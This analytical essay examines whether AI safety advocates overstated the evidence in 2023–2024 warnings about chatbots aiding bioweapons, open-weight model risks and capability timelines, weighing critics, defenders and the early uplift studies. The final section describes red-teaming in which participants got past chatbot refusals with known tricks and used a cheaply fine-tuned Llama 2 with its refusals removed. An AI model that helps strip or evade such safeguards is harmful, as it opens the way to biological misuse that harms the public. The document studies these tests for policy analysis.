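# Credibility costs of overstated evidence in AI safety advocacy, 2023–2024

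## The warnings of 2023 and 2024 and the terms needed to judge them

In 2023 and 2024 a loose group of researchers, nonprofits, lawmakers and company leaders argued in public that governments should put precautionary rules on advanced AI. These safety advocates warned that chatbots would help amateurs make biological weapons, that AI models released for anyone to download could soon cause a catastrophe, and that AI would become far more capable within a few years. Critics, many of them opponents of regulation, replied that the advocates had overstated their case, making claims with more confidence, generality or immediacy than their evidence could support. Some people who shared the advocates' concerns also worried about overstatement, because people who remember an exaggerated warning may ignore the next one.

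The argument began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, AI was still "mostly a story of astonishment" (Fortune, 2026), and there was no public backlash for a warning to draw on. Governments took an interest that autumn. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told the Commerce Department to study openly released models. Days later the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The governor vetoed it that September.

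### Three families of warning

The bioweapon warning reached the US Senate on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply specialist knowledge that was not available in textbooks or on Google. Amodei said that current models could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would supply all of it unless developers and governments put guardrails in place. He described the research only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could not check it. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) were less guarded about timing. After a classroom exercise at MIT, they concluded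 in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

At a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, Hinton compared releasing big models for download to being able to "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, 2024). He said bad actors could then fine-tune the models, or train them further for their own purposes. Hinton did not think anyone could slow AI research down, and he urged regulators to stop open release instead. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig was also worried about open release. According to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant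 risk but said future ones might.

Hinton also gave the clearest example of a capability forecast. In a lecture at Cambridge in late May 2023, Tech Monitor reported, he said he used to think machines smarter than people were 50 to 100 years away and now thought "it's more like five to 20". Two months later Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, told senators at the same hearing as Amodei that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach broadly human competence (Bengio 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

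Amodei gave senators an explanation for the speed. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training methods was doubling yearly. Together, these rates imply that the effective resources behind a model grow roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or 180- to 8,000-fold over three years. This very wide range measures the resources that go into a model and does not establish how much more a novice could do with the result.

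The three families of warnings depend on one another. Amodei's bioweapon warning combined a capability forecast with a claim about misuse, and the worry about open release was largely that nobody could enforce guardrails on a model once strangers had copies. If capabilities had stalled in 2023, most of the warnings in the other two families would no longer have applied.

### Uplift, marginal risk, open weights and conditions

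*Uplift* is how much more able a person is to do a task with an AI model than without it. Suppose forty people who have never repaired a bicycle each get an hour to replace a gear cable. Twenty may search the internet, and 12 succeed. The other twenty may also consult a chatbot, and 14 succeed. The chatbot's uplift is 2 people in 20, or ten percentage points. Reporting only that 70 per cent of chatbot users succeeded would be accurate but would omit the comparison needed to measure uplift. An experiment with this design is called an uplift study. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines such studies by their comparison with a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI.

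*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A new shop selling sharp knives adds almost nothing to the danger of stabbings in a town that already has ten such shops. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the study ordered by President Biden, compared open models with closed models, technologies such as search engines, and open models already in circulation. If a novice could learn much more from a new model than from a search engine, but nothing more than from a model released last month, the new model's marginal risk would be large against the first baseline and zero against the second. The agency sensibly cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

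Uplift is the help a tool gives a person with a task, while marginal risk is the danger it adds to a society that already has defences. People often confuse the two. A chatbot might greatly improve an amateur's written plan but add little danger if the amateur would still fail in the laboratory. For this reason, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out six steps for assessing a misuse risk: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six. It cautioned that an incomplete analysis could still be correct, but could not by itself demonstrate an increase in risk. As late as November 2026, most evaluations still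 lacked systematic comparison with existing tools and proprietary models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training and on which its behaviour depends, anyone can download, run and modify. A restaurant can stop serving a dish or turn a customer away, but once the chef prints the recipe in a newspaper, readers can cook it, alter it and pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through a file-sharing network that no single party controls, which made recall impossible in practice. (Hinton and many others in 2023 said "open source", a stricter term that also covers things like code, training data and the licence.)

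Because nobody can take back an open release, advocates wanted governments to decide on restrictions beforehand, when the evidence is thinnest. The NTIA recognized that researchers mostly test models that are already out, and that those tests reveal only so much about the next model. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the release it would have prevented. Critics could fairly say that the advocates lacked evidence, though the advocates could fairly answer that requiring it would delay action.

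A *conditional warning* is a claim that harm will follow if some stated event happens. "If it rains all night, the cellar will flood" is an example, and a dry night does not refute it. Amodei's testimony had this form, with the harm depending on both continued progress and missing guardrails. SB 1047 was also conditional, since it would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and their developers would have had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps if they found any.

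Adding conditions to a warning makes it more honest but also harder to disprove. If companies install guardrails and no attack follows, an advocate can credit the guardrails and a sceptic can say there was never any danger, and the absence of an attack doesn't show who is right. A conditional warning is useful only when people can observe the condition separately from the harm, for instance by testing what a model can do with its safeguards switched off.

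### Four things critics call overstatement

Critics have used "overstated" for complaints that need quite different evidence. For example, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published in April 2024 by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, listed a claim that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", Amodei's forecast, and calls to ban open models. ITIF answered all three with the controlled studies of January 2024, in which researchers found little or no measurable help from the chatbots of the day. Those results are directly relevant to claims about the chatbots of 2023, but only weakly relevant to Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026, and they cannot on their own settle whether a ban would have been excessive.

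An invented claim helps to separate the complaints. Imagine an advocate who says that chatbots teach untrained people to pick ordinary door locks.

If the advocate means chatbots now on sale, the complaint would be that the claim is false of present models. In principle, it is simple to test by giving novices a chatbot and a locked door and counting how many open it. Real warnings are often too vague to test this way. Hinton's remark about Radio Shack was in the present tense, but he named no model, and "big models" could mean those of 2024 or those of 2030.

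If the advocate says instead that chatbots will be able to do this by the end of 2025, that is a forecast, and critics can call it overstated if novices with the newest chatbot still fail after the deadline. Failure a year earlier is some evidence against the forecast, mostly as a hint about the trend. Amodei's window of two to three years closed in July 2026, so his forecast can now be judged. Hinton's range of five to 20 years runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can yet say that his forecast failed.

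Reporting a finding without its baseline is a subtler fault, because every word of the report may be true. An advocate might report that 12 of 20 novices opened the lock with a chatbot's help. Measuring how much the chatbot helped requires running the same trial with 20 novices who have only search engines and videos. If 11 of them also open the lock, the original trial was still sound, but it didn't justify the alarm.

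Lastly, the advocate may demand that every chatbot company obtain a licence before its product discusses locks. Critics may call this policy stricter than its evidence. It should be judged by whether it would be worth its cost at an honest estimate of the risk, and an absence of burglaries does not prove it foolish, because a policy is not a prediction. Suppose licensing costs $1 million a year and would halve a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million crime wave. It saves $2.5 million a year on average, so it is worth having even though there would be no crime wave in 99 years out of 100 without it. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, it saves only $250,000 a year, less than it costs. Legislators rarely have such numbers, so they face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench useless rules, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come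 first.

### Credibility costs

A credibility cost arises when an audience discounts a source's later warnings because of its earlier ones. Some discounting is reasonable, and how much is fair depends on what the source said. Suppose a listener thinks an advocate is as likely to be right as a sceptic who considers the harm impossible. If the advocate gave a 10 per cent chance of harm by a certain date and none occurs by then, the listener's confidence in the advocate should fall from 50 per cent to about 47. If the advocate had said 90 per cent, it should fall to about 9. Listeners who remember the warning but forget the probability may apply the larger discount even to an advocate who made the more cautious claim.

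Scientists are best placed to reject one conclusion and keep the rest, because they can read the methods, though they are also the most likely to notice a missing control group. Legislators rely more on the authority of others, and they put their own names to the claims they repeat. Wiener (2024) defended SB 1047 to a sceptical member of Congress in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, citing Amodei's testimony as evidence that Anthropic had identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from its models. The letter left out Amodei's two-to-three-year horizon and his proviso about guardrails. If the warning later looks wrong, a legislator in that position shares the embarrassment, and opponents of the next bill will remember it.

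Among the general public, a credibility cost is hard to distinguish from inattention. Fortune attributed the muted response to Hinton's warning in 2023 partly to circumstances, since data centres were not yet a political issue and there was no wider discontent for the warning to add to. By September 2026 the mood in Washington had changed as well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recorded alarm among Democrats and from the Republican senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China in the AI race, who called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Even if legislators trusted such warnings less after 2024, they still listened to a new one. But credibility belongs to particular sources, and Cruz's alarm in 2026 does not show how much he would trust the people who testified in 2023.

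## Three views on whether safety advocates overstated their evidence

Whether legislators had good reason to discount the people who testified in 2023 depends on what those people got wrong. Opponents of regulation say that advocates presented weak evidence as strong, and that governments would have done real damage by acting on it. Defenders reply that the warnings were about future models, and that critics misread requests for precautions as predictions of disaster. A smaller group inside the safety movement thinks the danger is real but that many colleagues spoke more confidently than the evidence justified.

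### The critics' case

Martin Makaryan of the Center for Data Innovation, an offshoot of ITIF, set out the critics' case in the article on biothreats that ITIF published on 30 April 2024. In 2023, he wrote, experts told policymakers that chatbots could give untrained people step-by-step help with dangerous pathogens. The warnings contributed to demands for rules he considered heavy-handed, including a central federal agency to oversee AI developers and a ban on openly released language models. Later research, he wrote, found that chatbots added little, because the information had never been as hard to find as the experts had assumed. He argued that rules adopted in 2023 would have missed the real biosecurity problem and stifled innovation. He thought governments would do better to strengthen existing biosecurity policies, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

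So the critics did support some action. Three weeks later, ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) sorted concerns about AI by the kind of response they warranted. It put bioweapons becoming easier to make among the concerns that warrant general regulation, and superintelligence among those that warrant policies other than regulation.

ITIF had opposed precautionary rules long before anyone ran a controlled study. In a statement (ITIF 2019), vice president Daniel Castro argued that policies built around "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" would slow the adoption of a technology that promised economic growth and social progress. ITIF gave the White House the same advice in April 2023 in *Biden Administration Should Avoid Pursuing Precautionary Rules for AI* (2023). The null results of January 2024 gave ITIF better evidence for a conclusion it already held. That doesn't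 make the conclusion wrong, but it is fair to wonder whether ITIF would have changed its mind if the studies had found an effect.

Other critics made narrower charges. The blogger 1a3orn checked the citations behind the bioweapon claims, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, later accused advocates of misjudging the pace of progress.

### Did the experts reverse themselves?

Makaryan claimed that the scientific, academic and tech communities had made an "about-face", but the people who were alarmed in 2023 were mostly not the ones who were reassured in 2024.

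Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, wrote the magazine article whose headline contained the words "horrifyingly easy". His academic work was more careful. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which he revised after President Biden's executive order that October, Sandbrink (2023) called the risks "still largely speculative" and pointed out that the MIT classroom exercise had no control group. He also asked for studies comparing chatbots with the internet, the kind of experiment that ITIF later cited against him. He stated as fact that chatbots could already help with parts of planning, but even in the magazine article he wrote only that such tools "may significantly increase" the risks.

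ITIF also quoted a 2023 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a think tank that works on nuclear and biological dangers. NTI's biosecurity programme had not changed its position either. On 9 April 2024, three weeks before ITIF's article, it joined three other organisations in a submission to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up. In the submission, *Response to the NSCEB’s Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) asked the commission to recommend mandatory testing of highly capable models for pandemic-level risks.

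Two organisations appear on both sides of ITIF's comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for regulation of models that could help create novel biological agents, and OpenAI's researchers later found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. These positions are compatible because Altman was talking about a class of models and the researchers tested only GPT-4.

RAND, a policy research institute, is the better example because the same three people wrote both of its reports on AI and biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) presented preliminary findings that chatbots could produce worrying text, and left the practical effect to later research. RAND wrote in its newsletter that October that it "remains to be seen" whether chatbots posed a new level of threat beyond what was already online. Three months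 later, in a second report with the same main title, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) found no statistically significant difference between attack plans teams made with and without a chatbot. They added that they had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful.

Makaryan wrote that the second report "essentially reverses the tone" of the first, which is a reasonable remark about tone. According to DailyAI, the researchers had raised the possibility in October that chatbots "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack". Still, they had left a question open in October and tried to answer it in January, which is ordinary research.

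ITIF's remaining source was *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a paper by staff of the biotechnology commission, NSCEB. The staff noted that the paper did not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. ITIF quoted a sentence from it but left out the opening words, "At this time". The staff had cited two sources for that sentence, and one was RAND's January report, so ITIF was partly counting RAND twice. The staff also urged developers to think about guardrails before models became more sophisticated.

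Experts had disagreed from the start, and some of the doubters of 2024 had been doubters all along. When Sandbrink's paper was new, Science|Business reported that Oliver Crook, an Oxford researcher who builds AI tools for biology, thought these systems were still "some way off" enabling people to create pandemics, though he too urged caution. In November 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to RAND's first report, arguing that a chatbot might save someone time over a search engine but would not do the hard laboratory work.

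Comparing an institution's reports is a poor way to detect a change of mind. By that method, RAND would seem to have reversed itself again since January 2024, but the later reports had different authors and covered newer models. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued the opposite of the January 2024 finding, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described a RAND report whose message was that the risk is "potentially catastrophic yet manageable".

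The critics would still have a serious argument without the claim of an about-face. They need only show that some advocates spoke in 2023 with more confidence than their evidence allowed. Soice and colleagues, who drew a sweeping conclusion from an exercise with no control group, are a fair example. But the critics relied too heavily on their own evidence. Six weeks before ITIF's article, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the reassuring conclusions from RAND and OpenAI might also be overstated, since the researchers had tested planning and access to information but not whether anyone could make a weapon.

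ITIF's claim about harm is weaker still. Makaryan asserted that early rules would have "seriously stifled innovation" but did not estimate by how much. A ban on open models might well have stifled it, but mandatory testing of a few very capable models is a much smaller burden. Hopkins and colleagues asked for such testing together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which works whether or not the buyer has used a chatbot. Makaryan presented technology-neutral policy as the alternative to rules for AI, but some of the advocates he was answering wanted both.

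### A precaution is not a prediction

Defenders argue that the serious warnings were about models nobody had built yet. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), one of the groups behind the April 2024 submission, said that present risks from AI in biology "are low" and that the worry is what a malicious person could do with future systems. A null result on a chatbot from 2023 does not contradict that view. Defenders would add that rules take years to write, which makes the evidence dilemma worse.

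The defenders then distinguish policies from predictions. Nobody says an airport's bag scanners have failed on a day when they find no bomb, and someone who wants developers to test models for dangerous abilities may expect most models to pass. The defenders conclude that a critic who accuses advocates of raising false alarms should be able to name a prediction that failed, not just list policies that look excessive in hindsight.

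At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end. The accusation was common by then. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns, had met it many times without seeing anyone cite a specific prediction that had since proved false, so that month she asked on Twitter for examples.

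Nobody sent one that met her standard. She also went back to five public versions of the accusation, and none cited a failed prediction. Some accusers treated calls for regulation as forecasts. But the best-known documents of 2023 gave no date by which disaster would strike. These were the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent of the pessimists.

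Her replies did turn up an awkward case. In a 2023 report, the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said that models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, meaning their goals departed badly from what people intended. It called for outside audits, strict security, and a commitment to pause or withdraw any model whose developer could not prove it trustworthy.

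The lower limit was so low that Meta's Llama 2, which anyone had been able to download since July 2023, had exceeded it before the Future Society's report came out. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations, more than eight times the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse conceded that the threshold was a mistake and contributed to the impression of crying wolf, but she maintained that it was a proposal and not a failed prediction.

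She was probably too generous. A threshold alone is not a prediction, but the Future Society also described what models above the threshold might do, and Llama 2 was above it. The proviso about misalignment keeps the description from being plainly false, but a reader in 2023 could still have concluded that a model already on thousands of hard drives might threaten human existence.

Hastings-Woodhouse also heard that StopAI, a civil resistance group, had once claimed that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked sudden extinction and had demanded that developers delete them all. She could not verify this, but thought that, if true, it was the most straightforward example of crying wolf she had found. She asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

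The search had limits, several of which she acknowledged. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, her followers leaned towards her side of the argument, and her standard was high. The larger problem is that she looked for failed forecasts of catastrophe, while ITIF's complaint was about evidence. Her search would not have caught a researcher who reported an uncontrolled exercise as proof, or an advocate who quoted a hedged finding without the hedge. She found no failed doomsday dates, which helps the defenders against that charge but is little evidence against the others.

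The airport comparison also makes the defenders' case look stronger than it is. Airports scan bags because people have carried bombs onto aircraft, whereas a proposal to license AI developers rests on someone's judgement that the danger is likely enough to justify licensing. That judgement can be badly wrong even if its author never wrote it down as a forecast, and legislators are entitled to ask for it.

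### Warnings without a date

If advocates avoid dates, critics can complain that nothing could ever show the advocates wrong. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have a stake in this debate because they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They wrote that a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, but they did not find that evidence.

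The objection applies to any advocate who says that sufficiently advanced AI will kill everyone but declines to say when. Each time a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the advocate can answer that the model was not advanced enough. The advocate's record never gets worse, so listeners can't use it to judge how far to trust the advocate. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, and Hastings-Woodhouse, who was broadly on his side, admitted that people had every right to be suspicious of disasters that can be postponed indefinitely. She also recognized that someone who believes AI could start improving itself rapidly at some unknown point, as many researchers think possible, can't honestly give a date.

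A warning without a date can still be tested if people can observe its conditions separately from the harm. For the bioweapon warnings, researchers can measure whether novices do better with each new generation of models. A rough yearly probability would also make a warning easier to test. A 10 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe implies about a 35 per cent chance of ten years without one (0.9^10), so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against that estimate. If the estimate were 50 per cent a year, the chance of such a decade would be about one in a thousand, and it would almost refute the estimate.

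The objection is therefore strong against advocates who give no date, rate or intermediate sign to watch for, but weak against Amodei, who gave senators a window of two to three years. Hastings-Woodhouse also set a deadline. She accepted that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared within ten years.

### Critics inside the movement

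Safety advocates disagree among themselves more than ITIF's talk of an about-face suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which revealed more opposition than expected to the movement's standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Some people close to the movement also publicised the evidence against its claims. On 26 January, Lizka (2024) posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* on an online forum used by many of the advocates' supporters.

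The most prominent internal critic is Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. In *Import AI 377*, a June 2024 issue of his newsletter, Clark wrote that he aired his own confusion in public partly in reaction to the "overconfident statements" he saw many people in AI policy make. He exempted MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, because its people had spent decades thinking about the subject. MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and Clark admired it for stating that aim clearly.

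Two issues earlier he had revisited one of his own warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. The company listed possible misuses, including misleading news articles, online impersonation and automated spam, and at first released only part of the technology. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. Many researchers were annoyed. Some called the staged release weird marketing, and others thought young people were making claims about a world they did not understand.

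Five years later, Clark judged that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with much better models that arrived far later, and with less effect than he and his colleagues had expected. They had missed perhaps the most disruptive use, which was people mass-producing low-quality text to make money online. Clark thought their mistake was asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, when few groups had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread once the tools became simple enough for anybody to use. He also regretted that some of the warnings had so little testing behind them. OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, which gave people something to debate, but it had run no experiment on impersonation.

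Holding GPT-2 back may also have been self-defeating. Other groups built and released comparable models, and Clark suspected that fewer would have done so if OpenAI had published its own. The delay could not have lasted long anyway, because training costs were falling quickly. Clark took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost $50,000 to train in 2019, doubled it to be cautious, and compared it with $500 for the same training in 2024. That is a 200-fold fall in five years, or a halving about every eight months. The programmer Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, thought the new cost was closer to $20.

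These reflections put Clark at odds with much of his own side. He argued that governments seldom give up powers, so advocates should ask for a few measures that would make sense in any future, such as systematic monitoring of what AI can do. He had become wary of developer licences, obstacles to large open-source models and a worldwide pause. He still accepted that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

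A single case cannot support all of this. Nobody can know how many imitators GPT-2 would have had if it had been released openly in 2019, and Clark also works for a company that licensing rules would bind. The case is good evidence for the more modest lesson that well-informed people can be right about a kind of harm but wrong by years about when it will arrive. That lesson applies both to advocates who said that the chatbots of 2023 were already dangerous and to anyone who concluded from the null results of 2024 that the danger had passed.

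Clark's 2025 essay "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", in *Import AI 410*, is about advocates who go into policy because they believe that AI could end the world, and the people who have to act on their warnings. It asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker whose morning already includes a land war in Europe, upheaval in world trade and classified reports of planned attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the policymaker makes this a priority. Other experts insist that AI is mostly hype, or that government should leave it alone.

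Every response has a drawback for the policymaker. Export controls anger a large industry, and a new institute takes scarce staff from other work. Negotiating voluntary commitments will draw allegations that companies have captured the government. Passing a law uses up political favours, and its sponsors must answer for the consequences for years. If it all works, the policymaker has averted a disaster that most people never knew about. The young adviser replies that these were the minimum steps needed to buy time.

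Clark took the fear seriously. In the same issue he wrote that "we should be sweating nervously" about a test on which an AI model had outscored expert virologists. But he thought that many advocates did not realise how strange they sounded and had too little sympathy for the officials they were lobbying. His essay suggests that even accurate warnings can exhaust a listener's patience if each one comes with a demand that no politician could satisfy.

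### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much economic growth to give up for safety, and no experiment will settle that. Much of the rest depends on facts that people can check.

One point of disagreement is what the chatbot experiments of 2023 showed. If the researchers never compared chatbots with a search engine, the critics are right that advocates had too little evidence for their claims about the models of the day, regardless of what later models turned out to do. Another is whether the studies of January 2024 were sensitive enough to detect a worrying amount of help from the models. ITIF's argument requires that they were, while the defenders need only show that the studies could have missed it.

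Later evidence matters more to the defenders' case, because it rests on dangers that had not yet arrived. Their case is stronger if novices with newer models outperform novices without them, especially in a wet lab, and weaker if years of progress made no difference. People have also had several years to misuse open-weight models, so the warnings about them can now be checked against what happened. If Clark's experience with GPT-2 is typical, the forecasts of rapid progress should have been right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

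The internal critics' claim that overconfidence damaged the cause is the hardest to prove. They need evidence that exaggerated warnings turned legislators against AI rules, and that opponents would have fought less hard if the warnings had been more careful. ITIF's record since 2019 suggests that it, at least, would have fought anyway.

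## What the 2023 chatbot experiments showed about biological weapons

Advocates who warned about chatbots and bioweapons in 2023 relied mainly on two exercises at MIT, a preliminary report from RAND and private tests at Anthropic. The researchers found that chatbots would discuss dangerous biology, often accurately, and that safeguards were easy to get around. But none had yet published a comparison between people using a chatbot and similar people using only the internet, so none had measured uplift, though some wrote as if they had.

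### An hour in a classroom

In a 60-minute MIT classroom exercise reported by Soice and colleagues, three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. By the end they had the names of four worrying viruses and general accounts of how scientists produce such viruses and where they buy materials. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

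In the methods section, the authors called this a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. They kept no detailed records and wrote the paper from what each group reported at the end of the hour. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much of a group's progress came from the chatbots. Nobody attempted laboratory work, and the authors acknowledged that the techniques were beyond the students' skills.

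In the abstract, the authors made a much bolder claim, that chatbots would put pandemic agents within reach of untrained people, but only after someone had "credibly identified" such agents. They did not think any of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, so they were warning about what would happen once scientists identified a more dangerous one.

Even with that condition, the claim went well beyond what the exercise showed. The students learned roughly how an expert would proceed, which is very different from being able to do it, and they might have learned as much in an hour with a search engine. The researchers conceded that chatbots could not yet walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mostly to the shortage of suitable viruses rather than to the chatbots' limits, but the exercise did not test that explanation.

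Their proposal for testing AI models depended more on the exercise than their proposal for screening DNA orders did. They wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen every order, which would be worth doing even if chatbots were useless to terrorists. They noted that experts had recognized the importance of screening since 2006. They also wanted independent experts to test every new model larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, before its public release.

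The most ambitious proposal was to remove the most dangerous publications from models' training data. The authors estimated from a "preliminary assessment" that these made up under 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They called the safety benefits "practical and immediate" and the harm to future research distant, but had not measured either.

### Seventeen people and two versions of Llama 2

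Soice and the biologist Kevin Esvelt also worked on a larger exercise published that October. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed as bioterrorists who wanted a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that would probably not spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

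Participants asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 openly malicious questions. Meta had trained the standard version to refuse such requests. Other developers had altered the second version, which the researchers called "Spicy", so that it would answer. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web for papers the models mentioned.

The standard model almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. The researchers then checked the conversations against a private list of the information a person would need. No participant found enough to obtain the virus by any route, though one came very close. False statements and invented references wasted a lot of the participants' time.

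When the researchers questioned the altered model themselves, they got all the key information in under an hour. But they had written the list of that information and, unlike a novice, could recognize a wrong answer.

Unlike the classroom exercise, the hackathon included a comparison, but it was between two versions of the same model, so it showed how much difference the safeguards made. Measuring how much either version helped would have required a third group with access only to the internet. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they were claiming only that chatbots made the information quicker and easier to understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. That is plausible, but testing it would also require a comparison, and nobody had timed people working without a chatbot.

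The researchers wrote in the abstract that releasing the weights of future, more capable models "will trigger the proliferation" of abilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents, however good the safeguards. The experiment supports the claim about safeguards, because it showed that a developer that releases a model's weights can't count on its refusals surviving. Altering Llama 2 cost about $200, whereas the researchers estimated that renting enough computing power to train it would cost $3 million to $6 million.

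The part about future abilities is an extrapolation. The researchers openly described taking the performance of current models and assuming that later ones would be more complete, accurate and accessible. That assumption was reasonable in 2023, but an experiment can't demonstrate what its designers assumed at the start. Later in the paper, they wrote that their findings "demonstrate" the danger from "sufficiently powerful" future models. That qualifier makes the statement nearly true by definition, since a model that could not help would not be sufficiently powerful. The hackathon could not show how soon such a model would arrive, which is what policymakers needed to know.

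The policy proposal was more careful than the abstract. Gopal and colleagues did not ask for a ban on open models, and they accepted that releasing current ones arguably did not yet do more harm than good. They wanted the law to hold a developer that released a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, liable for any catastrophe that followed, whoever caused it. Developers would have to buy insurance, which would cost nothing for a model with no feasible path to catastrophe. This would spare legislators from having to decide in advance which models were dangerous, but insurers would have to decide, and they would have needed measurements that the hackathon lacked.

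The hackathon also showed a weakness in the testing rule that Soice and colleagues had proposed in June for models "larger than GPT-3." If "larger" means more parameters, the rule would have exempted the Llama 2 model used in the hackathon, which has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. That model worried some of the same researchers in October.

### RAND's preliminary report and Anthropic's private tests

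RAND's October 2023 report claimed much less. Researchers posing as attackers questioned chatbots in fictional scenarios. According to Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, which summarizes the report, the chatbots gave no explicit instructions for making a weapon but did give guidance that could help someone plan an attack. The researchers left the practical effect of this guidance to later work, so their main conclusion matches their data.

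They were less careful in introducing the subject, where they wrote that attacks like those that had failed for lack of information might succeed once AI tools could supply it. That may be right, but whether the past attacks failed for that reason is a historical question that chatbot experiments can't settle.

Anthropic had put in more work, but outsiders could check less of it. The day after Amodei's Senate appearance, the company published a short account of its research, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information from its model, using a private interface without the monitoring applied to ordinary users. The model gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers only occasionally in most areas but often in some, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

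Anthropic concluded from this that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone would. It judged the effect "likely small today" but growing fairly fast. It also listed a comparison with a search engine among the important experiments still to run, so its belief that the model was more helpful than the internet rested on the experts' judgement.

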